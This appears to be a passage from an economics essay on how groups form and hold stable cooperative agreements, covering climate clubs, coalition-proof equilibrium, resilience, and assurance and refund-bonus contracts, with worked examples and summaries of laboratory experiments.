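Insiders can also penalise outsiders. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs", whose members would cut emissions and put tariffs on imports from countries that didn't. Karp and Sakamoto say he concluded that countries might need trade penalties to solve climate change by reasoning from one of the simplest models of this kind.

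In the contribution game, a penalty must be larger than 5 to make an outsider prefer joining. Suppose each insider restricts trade with outsiders, which lowers each outsider's payoff by 1. The penalty is then 5 with five insiders, which is too small, and 6 with six, which is enough. Once six players have bound themselves to join and to impose the restrictions, an outsider gets 13 by joining and 12 by defecting, and the advantage of joining grows as more players join. The penalties turn a dilemma, which has no tipping size, into a game with a tipping size of six. If all ten join, no one wants to leave, since leaving would lower her payoff from 22 to 18.

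Restricting trade usually hurts both sides. If each restriction also lowers the insider's payoff by 1, a player who joins six others still has to restrict trade with three outsiders, and the tipping size rises to eight. Insiders might also be tempted to keep trading with outsiders instead of penalizing them. A penalty is therefore most credible if insiders gain by imposing it, or at least lose very little.

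### When every insider is needed

Staying out is less tempting if the group would fail with one fewer member, as can happen with a threshold public good. Suppose, as in an earlier comparison, that contributing costs 8 and everyone gets 30 once six of the ten players contribute. Six insiders then get 22 each. Any insider who left would get nothing, even if the other five kept contributing, so the agreement doesn't need to be binding once its members trust one another to keep it. The outsiders get 30 each and have no reason to join. Six contributors also give the ten players the highest total payoff, because a seventh contribution would cost 8 and add nothing. The total is 252, compared with 220 if everyone contributed.

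The agreement is useful mainly because it settles which six players will contribute. Without one, a player has to guess whether exactly five others will contribute, since her contribution is decisive only in that case. If each of the other nine contributes independently with the same probability, the chance of exactly five is at most about 26 per cent. Her expected gain is then at most 26 per cent of 30, or about 7.8, which is less than the cost of 8, so a player who sees the others this way will never contribute. A named member of a group of six, however, knows that her contribution is decisive.

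This calculation comes from De Jaegher (2020), *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, which studies how cooperation evolves when groups form at random from a large population. De Jaegher found that raising the threshold can encourage cooperation. With ten players and the payoffs above, a player's highest chance of being the deciding contributor is 26 per cent if the threshold is five or six, but 39 per cent if it is two or nine. When nearly everybody must contribute and nearly everybody does, a player can be fairly sure that her contribution matters. The model does not include agreements, and De Jaegher did not test it on human subjects, but it shows why a demanding target can attract more contributors than a moderate one.

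### Outsiders who offset and outsiders who match

Outsiders in the contribution game don't respond to what the insiders do. In other games, outsiders offset part of the insiders' effort if actions are substitutes, and partly match it if actions are complements.

Offsetting is strong when people share a limited resource. *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli, 2022) gives an example with eight users. Each user's payoff is the share of the resource she takes multiplied by the share left at the end. Some users agree on how much to take, and the others see this and respond. A group of five is stable. In the table, payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, and the third row shows what would happen if the outsiders chose at the same time as the group of five.

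| | Insiders take in all | Outsiders take in all | Left at the end | Each insider's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 88.9% | 11.1% | – | 12.3 |
| Five agree, then the others respond | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Five agree, all choose at once | 20% | 60% | 20% | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| All eight agree | 50% | – | 50% | 31.3 | – |

The three outsiders take three quarters of whatever the five insiders leave. When the insiders move first, they foresee this, so they cut their use only slightly and gain almost nothing from the agreement. When everyone chooses at once, the insiders can't influence the outsiders' use, so they treat it as given, cut their own use much more, and end up worse off than with no agreement.

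Chakrabarti and colleagues find a similar effect among firms that collude in one market and compete in another. When the market they collude in is relatively large, the colluding firms can earn less than they would by competing, because outside firms expand. If the colluding firms commit to their output first, both they and the outside firms do better than under competition. But outsiders don't always gain when the group moves first. In the shared resource, if only two players formed a group and moved first, each would take a quarter of the resource, more than twice what each takes with no agreement, and the other six would be much worse off.

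Matching works in the opposite direction. It can bring in everyone, as in the threshold game, or it can be partial. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI laboratories. In an illustrative scenario not based on data, one laboratory cuts the share of its computing power used to make its systems more capable from 50 per cent to nearly zero, and its rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent. This achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in the risk of catastrophe that the same limit would bring if it bound all three.

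### A coalition that directs outsiders

In the models so far, insiders decide only their own actions. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, ask what insiders could achieve if their agreement also settled what everyone expects the outsiders to do. The same players meet in every period, and a fixed group of them forms a coalition. Membership doesn't change anyone's payoffs, and nothing binds the members, so they can only talk and then act.

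The coalition has power because a repeated game has many equilibria. It announces one that covers outsiders as well as insiders, and everybody expects everybody else to follow it, which gives each player a reason to follow it too. The agreement thus works as a focal point for a whole plan of future rewards and punishments rather than for one choice.

If the coalition could negotiate only once, at the start, this power would let it take everything an outsider would otherwise have had above her payoff in the equilibrium that is worst for her. It could threaten to switch to that equilibrium unless she paid. It could also ask her for effort now and promise to reward her later.

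The coalition can't keep such promises if it can renegotiate. Suppose it promises an outsider a reward next year for her effort this year. Once she has made the effort, the insiders will switch to the plan they would have followed without it if that plan is better for all of them. They will also call off a punishment that would leave them worse off. Miller and Watson prove that an outsider's prospects return to the same level whenever the coalition renegotiates, whatever she did before. She therefore ignores any reward or punishment that is due after the next renegotiation.

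This result holds for any game of this kind if the coalition can use threats to demand payments from outsiders. If custom rules out such demands, Miller and Watson need two further assumptions. Extra effort must bring a player diminishing returns, and her gain from shirking must grow faster and faster as the effort asked of her rises.

Insiders can still make long-term promises to one another. When they punish a member by giving her a smaller share of the coalition's gains, the other members get larger shares. Cancelling the punishment can't benefit every member, so it survives renegotiation. This lets the coalition make credible promises to pay outsiders. It promises an outsider money at the end of the period if she makes the effort, and any insider who fails to pay her part gets a smaller share from then on. If the coalition renegotiates every period, only such payments can get outsiders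 to do more than is in their immediate interest. If it renegotiates less often, promises about how it will treat outsiders in the future also work until the next renegotiation, and they work better when renegotiation is less likely.

The threat of losing future gains can support only a limited amount of effort and payment. The coalition has to divide that amount between motivating its own members and paying outsiders, and it should use it where it produces the most. Paying outsiders is often a good use. In Miller and Watson's example of countries reducing emissions, a coalition asks for more effort from an outsider than from an otherwise identical insider.

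Their simplest case has three identical countries, two of them in the coalition, which renegotiates in every period. A country's payoff is the total effort of all three minus the square of its own effort, plus or minus any payments. The table shows the results of their formulas for different degrees of patience. Full cooperation would give each country 2.25.

| | Effort of each insider | Effort of the outsider | Payoff of each insider | Payoff of the outsider |
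|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Next period counts for 43% of this one | 0.75 | 1 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Next period counts for 75% or more | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 |

In the second row, the insiders together pay the outsider 0.25. This makes her just willing to make an effort of 1, since she would get the same 1.75 if she refused the money and did what suited her. The insiders get slightly more than she does, whereas the usual complaint is that free riders get more. The formulas in Miller and Watson's example don't support their claim that this result is general. In the third row the outsider gets more than the insiders, as she does whenever the next period counts for more than about 57 per cent as much as the current one. Patient insiders ask for so much effort that they have to pay her a lot for it, and she also benefits from their own greater effort.

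The paper is a preliminary draft, and it leaves open whether the third country would enter the coalition. The coalition's power depends on outsiders treating its announcement as the plan that everyone will follow. If two rival coalitions announced different plans, neither could count on this. Paying for effort is less fragile, because an outsider who trusts the insiders to pay doesn't need to predict what the other outsiders will do.

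In the contribution game, insiders can also pay an outsider to cooperate. Three insiders value her contribution at 9, and she will make it for slightly more than 5, so they can buy it without admitting her to the group or relying on her to remember past rounds or expect future ones.

### Experiments on forming groups

Theories of stable size assume that players will form a group whenever they gain by it, even if others gain more. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl tested this in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). People in groups of four could set up an institution that would make its members contribute everything they had to a common project. They first said whether they wanted to take part, and the institution then needed the approval of everyone who did. Some institutions with fewer than four members would have benefited those members while letting the others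 benefit without having to contribute.

Participants often voted such institutions down. Most of the institutions they did set up included all four people, and these raised both contributions and earnings. The stable size was a poor prediction because people refused some partial agreements they would have profited from and reached full agreements where the theory predicts that somebody would stay out.

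The two findings may be connected. In the contribution game, an insider who vetoes a group of three gives up 1, while each of the seven outsiders loses 9. People who dislike being worse off than free riders might gladly accept that loss. Once outsiders expect the veto, they can no longer count on a free ride, and entering becomes more attractive. The insiders' resentment then has the same effect as an explicit minimum-participation clause. With only four people, one holdout is easy to notice and blame, so the effect could be much weaker in a group of a hundred.

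Astrid Dannenberg, Andreas Lange and Bodo Sturm got results closer to the theory in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014). When the rules required members to contribute whatever was best for the group as a whole, few people joined. A less demanding requirement didn't attract more members, even though it left less to gain by staying out. Participation and contributions rose substantially when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all, so that no member had to give more than she had proposed.

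## When insiders break the agreement together

The stability tests so far check whether one insider would gain by leaving while the rest stay. But insiders can also leave as a group, and they may gain by doing so even from a Nash equilibrium. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. In every other case nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets nothing, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together.

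The two ten-player games are less open to joint defection. In the threshold game nobody can get more than 10, so when everyone joins, no group can gain by leaving. In the contribution game, when all ten have joined, a player who defects alone gains 5. Two who defect together gain only 2 each, because each also loses the other's contribution, and three who defect together lose 1 each.

### Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

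Robert Aumann proposed the strictest test, strong equilibrium, in 1959. An outcome is a strong equilibrium if no group of players of any size can change its actions so that every member gains while the other players keep their actions the same. A group can be a single player, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

In the threshold game, everyone joining is a strong equilibrium, but everyone defecting is not, because six players could join together and get 10 each instead of 6. The contribution game has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect, and any three players would then gain by joining together. A fine of 6 for defecting would make everyone joining a strong equilibrium, since a lone defector would lose 1 and each of a pair would lose 4. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) proves that contracts signed before play can also make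 joint cooperation a strong equilibrium in the many-person prisoner's dilemma.

Aumann's test seems too strict when players can talk but can't bind themselves. It calls universal defection in the contribution game unstable because three players could agree to join, even though each would then gain 5 by defecting after all. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) therefore proposed a test for agreements that must be self-enforcing. A group's deviation counts against an outcome only if no smaller group inside it would gain by a further deviation that passes the same test. The definition starts with single players, whose deviations always count, and builds up to pairs, threes and so on. An outcome is coalition-proof if no deviation counts against it, and universal defection in the contribution game meets this condition.

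The difference between the tests is clearest with three players. Suppose their payoffs depend on how many of them join:

| | Each player who joins | Each player who defects |
|---|---|---|
| All three join | 8 | – |
| Two join | 0 | 0 |
| One joins | 0 | 16 |
| Nobody joins | – | 4 |

Everyone joining and everyone defecting are both Nash equilibria, but everyone joining is not coalition-proof. If everyone is joining, two of the players can defect together and get 16 each. Neither would then go back to joining alone, because that would reduce their own payoff to 0.

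If everyone is defecting, the three players could raise their payoffs from 4 to 8 by agreeing to join. But two of them would then do better by defecting together at the third's expense, so the agreement doesn't count under the coalition-proof test. Everyone defecting is therefore the only coalition-proof equilibrium, although all three players would prefer that everyone joined. Under Aumann's test, both the agreement to join and the pair's plan to defect count, so neither outcome passes.

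Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium either. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, give the example of three players who each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two win a penny each from the third, and otherwise they each pay him one. In any equilibrium where the players choose independently, the first two can gain by changing their choices together. If the first two instead toss one coin and both play the result, the third can do no better than guess, each player breaks even on average, and no group can improve on this. Even when players can coordinate their random choices, though, some games have no agreement that passes the test.

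Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, look instead for the least unstable outcome, which always exists. They find the largest gain per member that any group could get by deviating from each plan of play, and choose the plan that makes this gain smallest. In the contribution game, the gain is 22 when everyone defects, because all ten players could switch together. It is only 5 when everyone joins, because the best deviation is for a single player to leave. The smallest possible value is about 4.1, when each player joins 81 per cent of the time.

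By this measure, everyone joining is almost as stable as any plan can be, and the game's only equilibrium is the least stable outcome. This result depends on treating a switch to joining as a real option for the ten players, which coalition-proofness rules out. That makes sense if groups can bind their own members, but otherwise nobody could obtain the gain of 22.

### Public promises and private ones

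Coalition-proofness assumes that any group can arrange a deviation, but in practice this depends on who can talk to whom. In *Whom are you talking with?*, Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014) tested this with 210 subjects in Berlin. Each subject played the three-player game above for eight rounds, never with the same two partners twice.

Some subjects couldn't communicate. Others told both partners at once whether they intended to join, sent each partner a separate private message, or did both. Each round had four stages of messages before the players chose, so they had time to reach an understanding and revise it.

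Grandjean and colleagues predicted that players would believe and keep public promises to join, since the third player would see any plan by the other two to defect. With private messages, any two could secretly agree to defect. Everybody should foresee this, ignore promises to join, and defect. Adding a public channel shouldn't help, because two players could still make a secret agreement after promising in public.

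| Messages | Share of choices that were to join |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Public only | 65% |
| Private only | 21% |
| Public and private | 15% |

With public messages only, all three players joined in the agreement in more than half of the groups, and in 63 per cent by the final rounds. Under each of the other conditions, over 80 per cent of groups ended with everyone defecting. The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Subjects in both could make public promises, but those promises lost their value when subjects also had a private channel.

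Most of the damage came from deliberate double-dealing. When subjects had only private messages, 47 per cent of the time they ended up telling one partner they would join and the other they would defect. When they had both public and private messages, the most common combination was to promise publicly to join, repeat the promise privately to one partner, and tell the other they would defect.

The prediction was less accurate about what individuals believed. In theory, subjects who received only private promises to join should have ignored them, but about 80 per cent joined in the early rounds and more than a third still did at the end. Others exploited this, and the players who took longest to learn did worse as a result. The theory therefore describes the groups' final outcomes better than how they reached them.

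Private talk is harmful in this game because two players can double their payoffs at the third's expense. It does no harm in the threshold game, where no group of insiders would gain from a plan to defect.

### Resilience and immunity

An agreement can also fail because somebody defects without gaining by it. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, separate this danger from deliberate group defection. An outcome is k-resilient if no member of a group of up to k players can gain by the group deviating together. It is t-immune if the players who keep to the plan are no worse off whatever up to t others do.

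Resilience is stricter than strong equilibrium for groups of the same size because it fails if even one member of the group gains. Suppose everyone is defecting in the contribution game and one member of a pair switches to joining. She loses 5 and her partner gains 3, so the outcome isn't 2-resilient. Abraham and colleagues justify the stricter condition by noting that one player may control the others, for example by hijacking several computers on a network, or may threaten them or pay them from her gains. They limit the size of the group because large groups are hard to organise.

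Immunity allows for players who are careless or confused, or who want something unexpected. Halpern mentions the file-sharing network Gnutella, where users had no selfish reason to share files. Almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. These hosts helped other users, but a player with equally unusual motives could do harm.

In his example of an agreement with only one of the two properties, people are bargaining at a table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, so the agreement is fully resilient, but if even one person leaves for no good reason, everyone who stays gets 0 instead of 2.

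In the threshold game, everyone joining is resilient against groups of every size. It is also 4-immune, because if four players defect, the other six still get 10 each. When exactly six players join, the insiders still have no reason to defect, but if one does anyway, the other five get nothing.

The next table shows how much each member beyond the sixth is worth if the outsiders defect and each insider independently has a 5 per cent chance of defecting by mistake.

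| Insiders | Defectors the others can survive | Chance that at least six join |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 74% |
| 7 | 1 | 96% |
| 8 | 2 | 99.4% |
| 9 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 4 | 99.99% |

The seventh member is valuable to the first six as insurance in case members break the agreement. She adds nothing to what the six get when everyone keeps her word.

Spare members cause a problem if people can enjoy the result without joining. In the threshold public good discussed earlier, contributing costs 8 and everyone gets 30 once six people contribute. Six contributors gave the highest total when nobody made mistakes. With a 5 per cent chance of mistakes, a seventh contributor adds about 66 to the ten players' expected benefits and an eighth adds about 12, so eight is the best number. But in a group of seven, a member's contribution decides the outcome only if exactly one of the other six fails to contribute.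 This has a 23 per cent chance of happening, so contributing is worth about 7 to her and costs 8. Spare contributors protect the group from mistakes but remove each member's reason to stay, so the agreement has to be binding. The threshold game, by contrast, avoids this problem because a defector gets 6 there and a member gets 10.

A weakest-link game needs every player to join, so a single mistake makes it fail. With the same rate of mistakes, ten players would all join only 60 per cent of the time, and twenty only 36 per cent. Recruiting more people cannot help if everyone whose action matters already belongs. The only remedies are to make each member more reliable or to change the task so that it no longer needs all of them.

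Universal defection is much sturdier in the threshold game. Each player gets 6 whatever the others do, so the outcome is immune to other players' actions. It is also resilient against groups of up to five, and fails only when six can act together.

### Hiding when defection pays

Abraham and colleagues also show how to build an agreement that holds even when a group of players could break it together. In their main case, each player holds one piece of a secret, and nobody can read the secret without all the pieces. Every player wants to learn the secret but may also prefer that the others don't. If the players simply show their pieces, a group can hold back its own, look at everyone else's and be the only ones to learn the secret.

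The solution is to play several rounds, most of which are decoys. In each round, a trusted go-between gives the players new pieces, which contain the real secret with some probability α and otherwise contain nothing. Nobody can tell whether a round is real until all the players have revealed their pieces. If anyone withholds a piece, the others stop playing for good.

Suppose learning the secret is worth 10 to a player if everyone learns it and 40 if only her group does. Each member of a group that holds back expects 40α, so the group gains nothing if α is at most a quarter. With α at a quarter, the players need four rounds on average. This works against groups of up to nine out of ten players, and the players can replace the go-between with a joint computation. But whoever sets α has to know how much the players would gain by cheating.

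When all ten players' pieces are needed to recover the secret, a single faulty player who reveals nothing can stop everyone from learning it. If any six pieces were enough, the players could recover the secret even if four stayed silent, but six conspirators could also read it without the others' help. Requiring all ten pieces gives the most protection against conspiracy but the least against accidents.

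### Binding agreements and how the others regroup

*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) shows that three or more players can fail to use every possible gain even if they know all the relevant facts and can sign binding contracts, because some of them may prefer to leave before signing. Many economists have argued that people in this position will sign a contract that leaves no possible gain unused.

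One model starts all the players in a single negotiating room, which any group can leave to settle in a room of its own. Players in the same room can make binding agreements, but they take the actions of players in other rooms as given. Before leaving, a group has to forecast whether it will break up and whether the players it leaves behind will. Coalition-proofness doesn't require the second forecast, because it assumes that the others keep doing what they were doing. That assumption doesn't suit a contract, which the remaining players may abandon when somebody refuses to sign.

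In one three-player example, each player gets 2.6 if all act separately. If one acts alone and the other two form a pair, the loner gets 3.7 and the pair get 2.7 each. The pair stay together because each would get only 2.6 if they split, so a player who leaves the three-way agreement can count on 3.7. No agreement among all three gives everyone that much, so someone leaves, even though another outcome would be better for all three.

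The obvious objection is that the pair should meet again and sign that better agreement. Ray and Vohra accept that the model has a serious gap here, since it lets groups split but never merge. They reply that the new agreement would also be unequal, so one of the pair might then object to it and the bargaining would continue.

In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) work out how such forecasts affect regions that control pollution. Each region's payoff is the total effort of all regions minus half the square of its own effort. Groups form one after another and cannot change afterwards. A group of s regions chooses an effort of s for each member, so each member does more in a larger group.

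| Regions | If one stays alone, the others form | Payoff of the one alone | Payoff of each if all cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a group of 1 | 1.5 | 2 | all cooperate |
| 3 | a group of 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | all cooperate |
| 4 | a group of 3 | 9.5 | 8 | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | groups of 1 and 3 | 10.5 | 12.5 | all cooperate |

Ray and Vohra break the tie with three regions in favour of the larger group. With four regions, one can safely stay out because the other three will cooperate without it. If one of five left, the remaining four would split again, so no region can rely on the others to cooperate without it, and all five cooperate. A full agreement survives when the remaining regions would do badly without the one that leaves. The next sizes at which it survives are eight and thirteen regions.

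Ten regions split into a group of two and a group of eight. The two get 66 each and the eight get 36 each, compared with 50 each if all ten cooperated. The eight stay together because a region that left would get 33.5, as the other seven would then split into five and two. The total is 420 out of a possible 500.

With the same payoffs, the usual stability test gave a group of three and a total of only 143. The results differ because here players expect the others to break up after a departure. The same expectation held a group of nine together in the contribution game.

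The more hopeful figures depend on the assumptions that the remaining players split up when that is their best reply and that groups are permanent once they form. Ray and Vohra say that the second assumption matters and that it is unclear how to do without it. If the small group could reopen its decision later, or the large one could take in new members, the split into two and eight might not last.

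## Promises that bind only if enough others promise

A player who doubts that enough others will keep an agreement can make her own promise depend on theirs. An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only once a stated number of people have made it. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, taking backers' money only if a campaign reaches its target.

### Removing the fear

Suppose the players in the threshold game can sign a contract to join, which takes effect only if at least six of them sign. If fewer sign, the contract lapses and everyone keeps the old technology. Players who don't sign keep the old technology either way.

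| Others who sign | Payoff if she signs | Payoff if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 to 9 | 10 | 6 |

Signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better whenever at least five others sign. Without the contract, a player who joins when too few others do gets 0 instead of 6. The contract removes that loss.

The contract does not guarantee success, however. One signature changes nothing if nobody else signs, so everyone refusing is still an equilibrium. If signing has even a small cost, players who expect others to refuse have a reason to refuse too, but they have to be extremely pessimistic. If signing costs 0.1, a player should sign if she thinks there is at least a 2.5 per cent chance that five or more others will. The chance is that high if each of the other nine is just 21 per cent likely to sign. Without a contract, she would need each of them to be 54 per cent likely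 to join before she joined.

The contract works best here if it takes effect once six people sign. If the threshold were four, exactly four people might sign and get nothing unless others followed them. If it were ten, one careless person could block the contract for everybody.

### Why a clause does less against temptation

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) separates fear from temptation with the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. A resident who helps build it gets 900 if the others help too, but loses 100 if they don't, because the dike will be too low. A resident who stays home gets 950 if the others build it and 0 if they don't.

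The mayor can remove the loss of 100 by promising to start work only if enough people turn up. This persuades residents who would never knowingly free-ride and only feared wasting their effort. The rest would still rather stay at home and get 950 than turn up and get 900. To change their minds, the mayor has to announce that work will start only if everyone turns up, so that a resident who stays at home gets 0.

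The same clause seems to solve the contribution game. If all ten players must sign before anyone contributes, a player gets 22 by signing and 0 by refusing when the other nine have signed. If someone else has refused, she gets 0 either way, so signing is again never worse than refusing.

But if nine players have signed and the tenth refuses, the contract lapses, and the nine are supposed to give up and get 0 each. They would get 19 each by going ahead without her, so their threat to give up is not believable. If she expects them to go ahead, she refuses, because she gets 27 by refusing and 22 by signing. The other nine can reason in the same way, so if the signers are free to rewrite the clause, the number of signers falls back to the stable size of three, where the threat to give up is believable.

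The threat can work even if the others might not carry it out. The table shows how likely they must be to give up before the last player needed prefers to sign, assuming nobody else will sign in her place.

| Signers required | She gets by signing | She gets if she refuses and the others go ahead | Chance of giving up that makes her sign | Each of the others loses by giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
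| 4 | 4 | 9 | 56% | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 33% | 7 |
| 8 | 16 | 21 | 24% | 13 |
| 10 | 22 | 27 | 19% | 19 |

If the agreement requires all ten players, a one-in-five chance that the other nine will really walk away is enough to make the tenth join, because she would lose so much. But the nine also have the most to lose by walking away under this rule. A demanding clause therefore helps most when something outside the players' control, such as a deadline after which the project is impossible, makes the clause hard to rewrite.

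### Paying people whose pledge fails

In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied pledges in which people choose how much to give and get their money back if the total falls short of the project's cost. Suppose a project costs 300 and is worth 60 to each of ten people. Any set of pledges that adds up to exactly 300 is an equilibrium, provided nobody pledges more than 60, because anyone who pledged less would stop the project and anyone who pledged more would waste the extra money.

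Everyone pledging nothing is an equilibrium too, because no one would pay the whole 300 for something worth 60 to her. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this kind of outcome by requiring players to allow for small mistakes by others, a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. They show that a worthwhile project then goes ahead if everyone knows what it is worth to everyone else.

Tabarrok was less confident that people would avoid the bad outcomes. If all ten players in the contribution game must sign, any outcome with two or more refusals is an equilibrium, because no single player can make the contract succeed by changing her decision. There are 1,013 such outcomes and only one in which the contract succeeds.

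His remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which a promoter promises to pay the signers if too few people sign. Suppose that in the contribution game she offers each signer 1 if fewer than ten sign. A signer then gets 1 if the contract fails and 22 if it succeeds, while someone who refuses gets 0. Signing is therefore the dominant choice, whatever a player expects the others to do.

If the contract fails, the promoter pays at most 9 here, when nine players sign and one refuses. If everybody signs, she pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this with deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run because depositors know it would pay them if one happened. The promoter can also profit. In his model, she builds the good herself and charges each signer slightly less than it is worth to them, so she keeps nearly all the gain unless rival promoters force her price down.

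A bonus is cheap in the threshold game. If signing costs 0.1, a bonus slightly above that makes signing dominant. The contract fails only if five or fewer players sign, so the promoter risks about 0.5 in total. The cheapest subsidy considered earlier cost a little over 10.

The bonus counters temptation only if the contract really ends when too few players sign. If nine players sign in the contribution game, the promoter owes them 9, and they would still gain by going ahead without the tenth. She would gladly let them if that released her from paying. A player who foresees this compares 22 with 27 again, and signing is no longer dominant. Tabarrok assumes that courts enforce the payment, but the contract must also prevent the parties from agreeing to waive it.

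Free riding also returns if the contract needs fewer than all the players. With six required, six sign in equilibrium and get 10 each, while the other four get 18. There are 210 possible groups of six, and the players have no obvious way to choose one. If they can't coordinate, each might sign with the same probability. In equilibrium that probability is 61 per cent, and the contract gets at least six signatures 65 per cent of the time. If each signer gets a bonus of 5 when the contract fails, each player signs with a probability of 65 per cent and the contract succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The ten players' expected total rises from about 99 to 119, not counting the bonuses, and the promoter expects to pay about 6 in bonuses.

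Promoters seldom know how much people value the good, which is a harder problem. Tabarrok considers a case where each person values the good at anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the good costs nothing to produce. The most profitable contract requires about half of the people to sign, and it succeeds only about half the time, although the good is always worth having. The promoter can require a larger share when people's values are more alike.

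The promoter's profit comes from the chance that exactly the required number sign, so that every signer was necessary. This rarely happens in a large crowd. Under Tabarrok's formula, the profit in this case grows with the square root of the number of people, although he writes that it is proportional to the number itself. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on LessWrong, also finds square-root growth. By the formula, the promoter can expect about 2 from a hundred people who value the good at 50 in total, and about 20 from ten thousand people who value it at 5,000 in total. This seriously limits the use of these contracts to pay for expensive projects, unless the promoter can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

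### Laboratory tests

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students at Purdue University in groups of ten to compare pledges with and without a bonus. A project needed pledges totalling 300 within two minutes. It was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only her own value, and every project was worth more to the group than it cost. The students could pledge as often as they liked and saw each pledge as it came in. If a project failed, they got their money back, and for some projects they also got a bonus of 20 per cent of what they had pledged.

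The fundraiser in the table is hypothetical. She pays the bonuses and keeps the difference between the money raised and the cost of the project.

| | Money back only | Bonus for all pledges | Bonus for pledges in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a project failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonuses per project | – | 21.4 | 12.8 |
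| Fundraiser's average return if a project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Fundraiser's average return if a project costs 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

With the money-back guarantee alone, more than half of these worthwhile projects went unfunded, and pledges often fell far short of the target. In the projects that failed, 22 per cent of students pledged nothing, compared with 8 per cent when there was a bonus. This is what one would expect if a bonus mainly prevents the outcome where people give little because they expect others to do the same.

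Many projects with a bonus still failed, although *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) predicts that the good is always provided in equilibrium as long as the bonuses don't exceed its net value. Here that value averaged 300, and the bonuses could never reach 60. The failures seem to come from a contest over who pays the last part. When all pledges earned a bonus, the typical project didn't reach the point where one person could profitably complete it until ten seconds before the deadline. With the early bonus, it reached that point after about a minute, which left more time to settle who would pay.

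Cason and colleagues conclude that bonuses can pay for themselves. The table supports this only for the early bonus, and its advantage over no bonus is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. The students could also choose between two projects at a time, usually with different bonus rules, so some projects without a bonus may have lost pledges to a more attractive one. However, the paper found that the other project's features usually made no significant difference.

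Real promoters may also have bad projects. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), a project went ahead only if both investors put in $1. A good project returned $3 to each, a bad one lost their money, and an investor who stayed out got a safe $1.50. The promoter knew which kind she had and could offer a $1 bonus to an investor who backed the project alone. She paid the bonus herself, so offering it was riskier if investors were likely to recognise her project as bad.

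Promoters offered the bonus for 70 per cent of good projects and 31 per cent of bad ones. Good projects were funded 45.9 per cent of the time when promoters chose whether to offer bonuses, compared with 17.5 per cent when the computer assigned them at random. The chosen bonus therefore helped partly because investors could treat it as a sign of the project's quality. But the sign was unreliable, and 31 per cent of the bad projects that offered a bonus were also funded.

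In the most recent test, participants had an even stronger temptation to stay out. When a developer needs several owners to sell their land, an owner can earn more by holding out while the others sell. *Breaking Ground* (2026), Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post about his new paper with Cason and Zubrickas, reports that a bonus raised the number of sales by 35 per cent in the second half of the sessions. The bonus also nearly doubled how often enough owners sold.

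In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says that refund bonuses work in the laboratory. All four studies support this, but they share two authors, and the main ones involved a few dollars and projects designed by the experimenters. The studies are good evidence that bonuses raise the chance of success, but not that a promoter could raise money for a real dike.

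### Entry-into-force clauses

Treaties often use an assurance contract without a bonus, called a minimum-participation clause. The treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. The minimum may be a number of countries or their combined share of the problem. Klis (2015), in *Essays on Externalities and International Cooperation*, reviews several theories of how high it should be.

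In a model by Black, Levi and de Meza, a treaty that takes effect only if a minimum number of countries sign improves on an ordinary treaty whenever that minimum is higher than the number that would join the ordinary one. This result assumes that countries negotiate only once. If there are several rounds, a country whose signature the others need has a reason to delay and ask for more.

The signatories may also choose the minimum themselves. Suppose ten identical players vote on it before they know who will sign, and they trust the clause to hold. In the contribution game, each extra signer raises the total by 22, so they would all vote for ten. The earlier threshold public good costs each contributor 8 and gives everyone 30 once six contribute. If the minimum is six, each player has a 60% chance of contributing and getting 22, and a 40% chance of free-riding and getting 30, for an average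 of 25.2. If the minimum is ten, each player gets 22. All ten would therefore vote for six, even though four of them would then free-ride.

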